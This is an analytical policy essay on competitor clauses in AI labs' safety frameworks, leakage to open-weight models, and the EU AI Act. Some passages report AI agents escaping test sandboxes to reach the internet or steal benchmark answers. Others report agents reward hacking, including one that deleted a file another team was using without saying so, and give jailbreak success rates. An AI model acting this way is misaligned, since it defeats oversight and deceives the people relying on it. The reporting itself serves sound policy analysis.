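The argument that careful companies fall behind is much stronger for pauses than for most individual safeguards. A pause can set a company back by months. Continuous monitoring is less of a setback but still expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons probably drives away few paying customers. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that strict safeguards leave a company better prepared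 for future regulation.

The effect of a new safeguard also depends on where departing customers go. As in the earlier break-even calculation, the safeguard still helps if they move to a developer no more dangerous than their old one was before adding it.

Anthropic argues that a responsible developer that falls behind would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, a loss that the calculation leaves out. This could matter more than lost customers, because other companies can adopt a safety technique that one company invents. But the argument requires a company to judge how much worse off the world would be without it, and a company has obvious reasons to overestimate that.

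### From an emergency exception to a new starting point

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. The company committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

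In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

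The exception was easy to miss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception was in a footnote and that many people thought the pause commitment was binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced that commitment. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans still include its filters, access controls, security measures and other existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. At higher capability levels, the previous policy had required security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Version 3.0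 made this a recommendation for the industry.

Williams and Freund identify a less obvious change. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This makes a big difference when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because that uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas it used to be a reason to keep the stronger ones.

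Anthropic also had a reason for the rewrite that didn't depend on competitors. Reaching a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing their own goals.

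### The three scenarios in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Its Appendix A sets out three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
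| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

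A model would count as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

Now suppose that Anthropic and one careless competitor both have such models. Neither commitment to delay applies, because the competitor is level with Anthropic and not all of Anthropic's competitors have strong safety measures. A single careless company at the frontier is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both commitments. Under Basel III's reciprocity rule, by contrast, one country's refusal to apply a capital buffer doesn't free the others from applying it.

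Even then, if Anthropic considered the industry's overall risk high and relied partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it would have to publish what it knew about competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to bring about regulation. If marginal risk were a major factor in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the risk report. These duties don't forbid going ahead, but they make the decision more visible and harder to take casually.

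Appendix A also leaves Anthropic free to pause in any other circumstances. The company admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework labels dangerous capabilities High or Critical. If another developer releases a system at one of those levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. According to the text that Williams and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Constantin reported that OpenAI was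 rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these conditions may change.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, which allows it to lower a model's recommended protection against theft if the model isn't meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also wrote that its security recommendations would have "limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

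Marginal reasoning is most convincing when anyone can download an equally capable model, because securing a second one against theft then achieves little. It is less convincing when the other model is merely easier to steal, because a thief might fail to steal it.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". Taken literally, this test would allow two companies to release equally dangerous models and neither model would reach the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test. They compare the general problem to the case of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure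 at their mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

### What a company would have to verify

Williams and colleagues break down what a developer would have to establish if it wanted to relax its safeguards against hacking because a competitor's model seemed just as good at hacking and less well protected.

A company invoking a clause that depends on what competitors do would need to show that the competitor's model has crossed the same capability threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases and test results that aren't comparable with its own, and the competitor may have exaggerated them.

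The company would also need to know that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and testing a released model may not reveal everything its developer did to make it safe. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different methods. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, which helps, but they lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

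Finally, the company would have to decide what counts as a meaningful increase in total risk, then show that lowering its safeguards wouldn't cause one. The policies don't explain how to carry out any of these steps.

A company's mistakes about its competitors are also unlikely to cancel out. If it overestimates a competitor's capabilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, it will conclude that it can relax its own safeguards. Commercial pressure makes these mistakes more likely, because relaxing safeguards saves money.

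### When one more careless developer adds risk

Even if the company gets all its facts about the competitor right, whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. The companies' argument works best for misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to hurt others. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same help may not add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which this is true for two equally capable models.

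A terrorist can turn to a less protected model only if they know that it exists and can help. One who doesn't know this may try a famous model, be refused, and give up. If the famous model's developer then lowers its safeguards, that person gets the help they wanted.

Switching to the other model also has to be easy. It probably is in most cases, although running a model on one's own computer takes more skill and equipment than using a website. Evidence on open-weight models can show how often people make the effort. Some activity may stop rather than move, as happened with about half of the viewing time that restricted sites lost under age-check laws.

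The third condition is that two poorly protected models together are no more useful to an attacker than one. An attacker might use one model to plan an operation and another, better at programming, to write the software for it. Williams and colleagues consider this condition unlikely to be met and the other two questionable.

The argument mostly fails for accidents, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm that a developer's own safeguards prevent. Accidents are harms from a model behaving in ways nobody intended, such as giving dangerous medical advice, and they increase with the number of people exposed. In an invented example, three developers have 100 million users each, and their models seriously harm one user in a million each year without safeguards and one in five million with them. If only one developer lacks safeguards, 100 + 20 + 20 = 140 people are harmed each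 year. If a second developer drops its safeguards too, the total rises by 57%, to 100 + 100 + 20 = 220.

A company that removes human approval from its payments agent because a competitor did so exposes its own customers to accidents they would otherwise have avoided, such as the agent misreading an invoice and paying the wrong amount.

The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of carelessly built systems. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, for two systems and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, for ten. The risk would be lower if the same flaw caused all the failures, because they would tend to happen together. It could be higher if escaped systems shared code and strategies, a possibility that Williams and colleagues raise.

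A competitor's lack of safeguards could therefore justify a company in relaxing its protections against misuse but not those against other risks. For example, it is a better reason to relax a filter for dangerous biology than to relax the monitoring of agents.

### How standards can erode

Clauses that depend on competitors' behavior can lower standards across the industry even when companies judge that behavior accurately. The least responsible company can set the baseline for the rest, and if it drops a safeguard, others could quickly do the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would limit how far it lowers its own standards, but a company can keep that promise by being only slightly more protective than its least protective competitor.

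Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose ten companies, one after another, each make a change that raises total risk by 5% over its current level, and each considers the increase too small to matter. Together, the changes raise risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A company would notice this increase if it compared each change with a fixed starting level, but not if it looked only at its competitors' latest models.

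Formal models of AI races show why better information may not solve this. In a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. In the model, disaster becomes more likely as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that taking fewer precautions might win it the race. Competitor clauses give companies a reason to gather information about each other's capabilities. Information about a competitor's safeguards could have a different effect, especially if companies have promised to match them.

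Han and colleagues found in a 2022 model that voluntary safety commitments could prevent a harmful race when other developers or an institution punished those who broke them. AI companies today face little such punishment. A company that finds its policy too strict can rewrite it, and the main penalty is damage to its reputation. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's pause commitment had raised that penalty, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny.

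### The companies' replies

Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He wrote that the policy had always allowed for revising key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepted that it was easy to get a different impression. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

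Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic might have fallen behind if it had honoured the pause commitment, and using the exception would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought it more honest to drop the commitment openly and publish regular reports on the risk. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

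The same critics also argued that if, as Anthropic argues, no company can safely act alone, Anthropic should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone. Its chief executive has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined US legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves and govern the pace of the most advanced development.

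Amodei also argues that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts talented people and its competitors copy it to avoid losing them. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

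This account comes from someone with a stake in the answer, and being interested in a practice isn't the same as adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that some candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about how much recruits care. His larger objection is that Anthropic tries to lead the industry in capability as well as safety, and so encourages others to race on both. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can raise standards without leading.

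### What companies have done so far

No company appears to have publicly used one of these clauses to lower a safeguard. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI has promised to announce any reduction it makes under its clause. Other companies could make similar decisions without outsiders noticing, for example by deciding that a model falls below a threshold because competitors already offer comparable ones.

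Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy is the closest example. Anthropic cited competitors' behaviour as a reason to drop a commitment before any competitor had done what the old exception required. The rewrite removed no existing safeguard, so its effect depends on what Anthropic does as its models become more capable.

The evidence that companies copy one another's policies is better. Anthropic published the first one, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. Governments were partly responsible for this spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025. The frameworks then became a basis for laws, including California's SB 53, that bind companies whether or not they volunteered.

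The weaker provisions may have spread the same way. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind added competitor language in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. This order is consistent with copying, but three companies under the same commercial pressure could also have reached the same idea independently.

In the second half of 2026, two leading developers paused or delayed some training despite the competition. In August, OpenAI paused some of its advanced training after a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face and signs that OpenAI's Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first Critical model and said it needed stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month,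 after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and the leaders of other large AI companies supported him, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

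These decisions weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They don't show that one company's restraint leads others to follow, because OpenAI was responding to problems with its own models and Anthropic described its delay as a precaution. Lotz reported that both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage will depend partly on whether less careful developers use the time to catch up. It was too early to tell by early December, when Anthropic's delay had been public for less than a week.

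## Open-weight models: whether users refused by one agent turn to another

An AI company has its best excuse for relaxing a safeguard when a competitor has released an equally capable open-weight model, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download. The competitor can't take the model back, because people already have copies.

Governments have the same difficulty. The approval rule in the payments example works through a provider, which can demand approvals, keep logs and close accounts. A company that downloads a model and builds its own payments agent has no outside provider. Only a rule for users of agents would cover that company, and such a rule is harder to enforce.

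According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor for misuse, fix weak safeguards for all users, choose who uses the model or withdraw it. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them unmonitored.

The best open-weight models are so large that companies keep some control over their use. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good laptop has. Most customers would therefore have to rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor them and could be covered by a rule. The model's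 size is less of an obstacle to a criminal group that can rent its own servers or make do with a smaller model.

### Who has a reason to switch

An accounts department that dislikes approving an agent's payments wants to pay the right people. It may put up with the approvals if the agent is good, and may even like having a record of who approved what. A fraudster who wants an agent to send fake invoices can't use one that refuses, however good it is. Fraudsters may therefore be the first to switch to other agents, and a large share of the harm may then happen through those agents.

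Ordinary customers also choose open-weight models for reasons unrelated to safety rules. AISI points out that they can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it not to change. Open models are often cheaper too. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, weighs the value of the most intelligent model, which its author still pays for, against the huge savings from using an open model once it can do the same task. Growth in the use of open-weight models is therefore weak evidence of leakage.

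People who want help with a cyberattack can get it from an open model. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete attack from a given software vulnerability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models, but its safeguards didn't block the work, and it helped without pushback, according to The Decoder. A hacker refused by a closed model could have used Kimi K3 for the simpler attacks, though the test didn't measure how many did.

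To count the users who switch models after a refusal, researchers would have to follow the same people from one model to another, as the Comscore panel followed viewers from Pornhub to XVideos. A developer that bans an account may be unable to tell whether the user gave up, opened a new account under a false name or downloaded a model. Only the download is leakage, since a new account is circumvention and giving up is what the ban was meant to achieve. A hosting company's usage figures show people arriving, but not whether another model had refused them.

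Some people also get what they want without switching to another agent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7% and 6.2%, respectively.

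Even at these low rates, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed. If each attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%). OpenAI can notice someone making 50 attempts and close the account, but nobody can monitor or cut off a model running on the attacker's own computer. For a persistent attacker, the lack of monitoring may therefore matter as much as the lack of refusals. An attacker who gets an answer would still have much to do to turn it into a weapon.

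### How far open-weight models trail

Someone who wants to switch also needs an open model that is good enough for the job. Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability.

On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

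The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Earlier releases don't show a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 in 2026. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but customers can choose only from the models on offer.

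Other estimates of the gap measure different abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it has an interest in showing that the gap is small. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates those with public data from those with private data.

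| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
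| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates of open models' lag may be too low, given the difference between public and private benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, so open models may be further behind on unfamiliar work than their public scores suggest.

The gap may also be wider for the long tasks that people give to agents. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. But in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also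 couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

Open models were much cheaper. A long run on one of these networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, so part of its saving reflects weaker results. But on short tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. These are list prices, and the real cost of running the open models may differ.

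Whether a task costs $12 or 28 cents matters a great deal to a company that runs a million tasks a month, but hardly at all to a criminal who hopes to steal thousands of dollars. Price is therefore more likely to make ordinary customers switch to open-weight models, and those who switch lose the closed developer's safeguards whether or not they wanted to.

### Why the gap delays leakage

A customer can't move a task to an agent that is unable to do it. Mozilla's figures give an idea of how many tasks this keeps in place. It measures a task by how long a person would need, and a model by the longest task it completes half the time. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can:

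2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

If the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open model can manage one of about 7 hours. A safety rule for closed agents would then push few 10-hour jobs to open models, even if customers found the rule annoying. But a person can pay an invoice in minutes, so the capability gap would do almost nothing to stop customers from switching to open models to avoid the approval rule.

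The gap also keeps any particular task beyond open-weight models for only a limited time. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, combined four tests into a score on which the best result of each period counts as 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 95.5. By that December, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1. Customers who had needed GPT-4o in the summer could switch by the end of the year, although developers of closed models had by then moved on to harder tasks.

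Leakage should therefore be low for the newest uses of AI and rise for each use as open models catch up. Early studies would miss much of this leakage, as with carbon prices.

Delay can still be valuable. Suppose a new closed model could help criminals carry out 100 attacks a month, and its safeguards stop 80 of them. Five months later, an equally capable open model appears, and everyone the safeguards stopped switches to it. By then the safeguards have blocked 400 attacks, and they block no more after that. If companies used those five months to repair their software, many of the 400 attacks will never happen. If they didn't, the criminals may carry them out later. AISI describes the gap as a short window for defenders to prepare.

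Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued from a 1.74-fold difference, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Two fitted trends are weak evidence for that forecast, and hacking tests don't show the same pattern. On those tests, the gap narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. It has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

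### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that a rule doesn't cover may still limit what its model can do. Moonshot said it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it didn't want to extend what freely available models could do. Unlike monitoring, this safeguard applies wherever the model is run, because users can't activate knowledge the model never acquired.

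Moonshot tested the effect on its own benchmark of attacks on real software flaws. The results, as Constantin reports them, were:

| Open-weight model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than the old one. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

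Without the cut, Moonshot's Kimi would have scored 90.5%. With it, the best score among the open models in this comparison was 85.7%, from DeepSeek's model. Moonshot's decision therefore lowered the best score available to an attacker by 4.8 points, about half the drop in Kimi's own score. The other half had no effect on the best available score because DeepSeek's model had already been released. Even so, Moonshot did better than a company that uses DeepSeek's score to justify releasing a model that scores just as high.

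These figures come from Moonshot, which has an interest in appearing both capable and careful. AISI's later tests suggest that the released model is still good at hacking. On three simulated networks with better defences than AISI's earlier ones, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI's tests don't show how much the cuts achieved, which would require testing the uncut version on the same networks.

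The cuts don't seem to have put off ordinary customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. If a safeguard loses a developer few customers, the developer might adopt it without a rule, and other developers might copy it.

The case also shows that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its models. Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without objection in July. Three months later, the same company released a successor from which it had deliberately removed hacking material.

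### Cheating by agents from American companies

The differences among American companies are even larger. Gray Swan tested how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks by appearing to succeed without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it. A payments agent might similarly mark invoices as checked without checking them.

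Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Such tests are useful because most public data on model safety comes from the developers themselves, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors") points out. The table combines the article's figures with Gray Swan's own. All the models in the table are closed and come from developers owned by American companies.

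| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a customer who wants an honest agent would have to look up the particular model rather than rely on the developer's name.

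A model's country of origin and openness give a customer some indication of how likely it is to cheat. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American chip company Nvidia were among the worst, although Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more. With only 20 models, it is hard to separate the effect of openness from that of a developer's size, money or priorities.

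Serious failures have also occurred with both closed and open-weight models. In July 2026 a group of agents from OpenAI, an American developer that kept their weights private, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking evaluation, according to InternetUA. In August Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

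The break-even point depends on which model a customer leaves and which one they choose. Suppose a rule leads a company to replace Claude Fable 5.2 with Grok 4.7, and harm rises in proportion to cheating. Each task that moves would cause about 12 times as much harm. If the rule removed 80% of the harm from the tasks that stayed, it would stop reducing total harm once about 7% of tasks had moved. A company that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Claude Fable 5.2 would instead cut the harm from its tasks by more than 90%. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating, so its rates don't measure harm in everyday use, but a move between two American providers could still matter more than a move abroad.

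## The EU AI Act: how firms and other governments responded

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based, so a developer can't escape it by moving its headquarters. It also applies to businesses in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes this last category more broadly, as systems whose results affect EU citizens. But the test is where people use the output, so a Texas bank that uses AI to judge a French expatriate's loan application is outside the Act.

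Hosting a model on foreign servers doesn't exempt a firm from the Act. The European Commission's guidelines treat selling access through a programming interface as putting the model on the market, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Many foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover for most serious breaches and 7% for banned practices.

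If the approval rule in the payments example worked this way, a customer couldn't avoid it by hiring a well-known provider abroad, but could still hire a small foreign provider that ignores the law, as XVideos ignored Texas's. The Act also doesn't cover an agent that a developer builds, tests and sells entirely outside the EU.

A developer that dislikes the Act can follow it everywhere, make a separate European version of its product, keep the product out of Europe, or leave Europe entirely. Companies have tried all of these except leaving, though often in response to other European laws.

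### Agents that reached Europe late or not at all

The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) recorded that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, was not available in the EU at first. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, was also unavailable in most of Europe at launch, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a log of product changes, lists two features of the Codex agent that were also unavailable there at launch. One lets Codex click and type in Windows programs, and the other, Record & Replay, turns a task that a user demonstrates into a reusable skill.

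The most capable of these products are also the most recent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe "dots", agents that work continuously on their own cloud computers, even between conversations. Constantin (2026) explains in *Google adds three features to its AI plans* that Google's Gemini Spark runs errands using a customer's browser, saved passwords and logged-in accounts. The European Economic Area (EEA) in the table is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

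| Agent or feature | Launch elsewhere | Availability in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | US in January 2025, UK and others in February | EU on 13 March 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Not in the EEA or Switzerland at launch |
| Codex on Windows programs | 29 May 2026 | Not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK at launch |
| Record & Replay | 18 June 2026 | Not in the EU, Switzerland or the UK at launch |
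| Gemini Spark | Over 160 countries in July 2026 | Still not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK on 9 September |
| Dots | 29 September 2026 | Not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK on the Pro plan at launch |

Some of these gaps were short. Europeans waited seven weeks longer than Americans for Operator, and OpenAI eventually offered ChatGPT agent in every country it served, before retiring it. Other gaps have lasted. Dots appeared in European subscribers' apps on the morning of 13 November, but Kurfürst (2026), in *ChatGPT do Evropy na moment pustilo úžasnou funkci* ("ChatGPT briefly released an amazing feature to Europe"), reported that this was a mistake and that the Pro plan in Europe still didn't include them.

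Withholding Spark from Europe isn't leakage, because it reduces agent use there without leading Americans to use Spark more. Leakage would occur if French customers switched to a less careful agent whose developer ignores European law, but no study has measured how many do. Some might also reach Spark through a VPN, which would be circumvention.

It is also unclear how much risk Europe avoids. Google already requires a person to approve Spark's payments, so the agent Europeans are missing has the constraint described in the payments example. Businesses in the EU use many other agents. Agents produce more than half of the output on OpenAI's business platforms there, according to webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026). The same OpenAI report found that European agent use still trails other markets, as Hale (2026) noted in *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'*. OpenAI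 sells agents, so it benefits from describing this as a gap that Europe should close.

### Which law causes the delays

The best available study found little evidence that the AI Act caused late launches, although the Act gets much of the blame for them. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, 11% were late or missing in the EU and 7% in the UK.

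The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 (82%) mainly to regulation. It found that the main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the 68. Images, audio and live video faced more obstacles than text. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

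The UK kept data protection laws much like the EU's after leaving, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI suggests this is because EU regulators enforced those laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. Enforcement can therefore matter as much as the text of a law.

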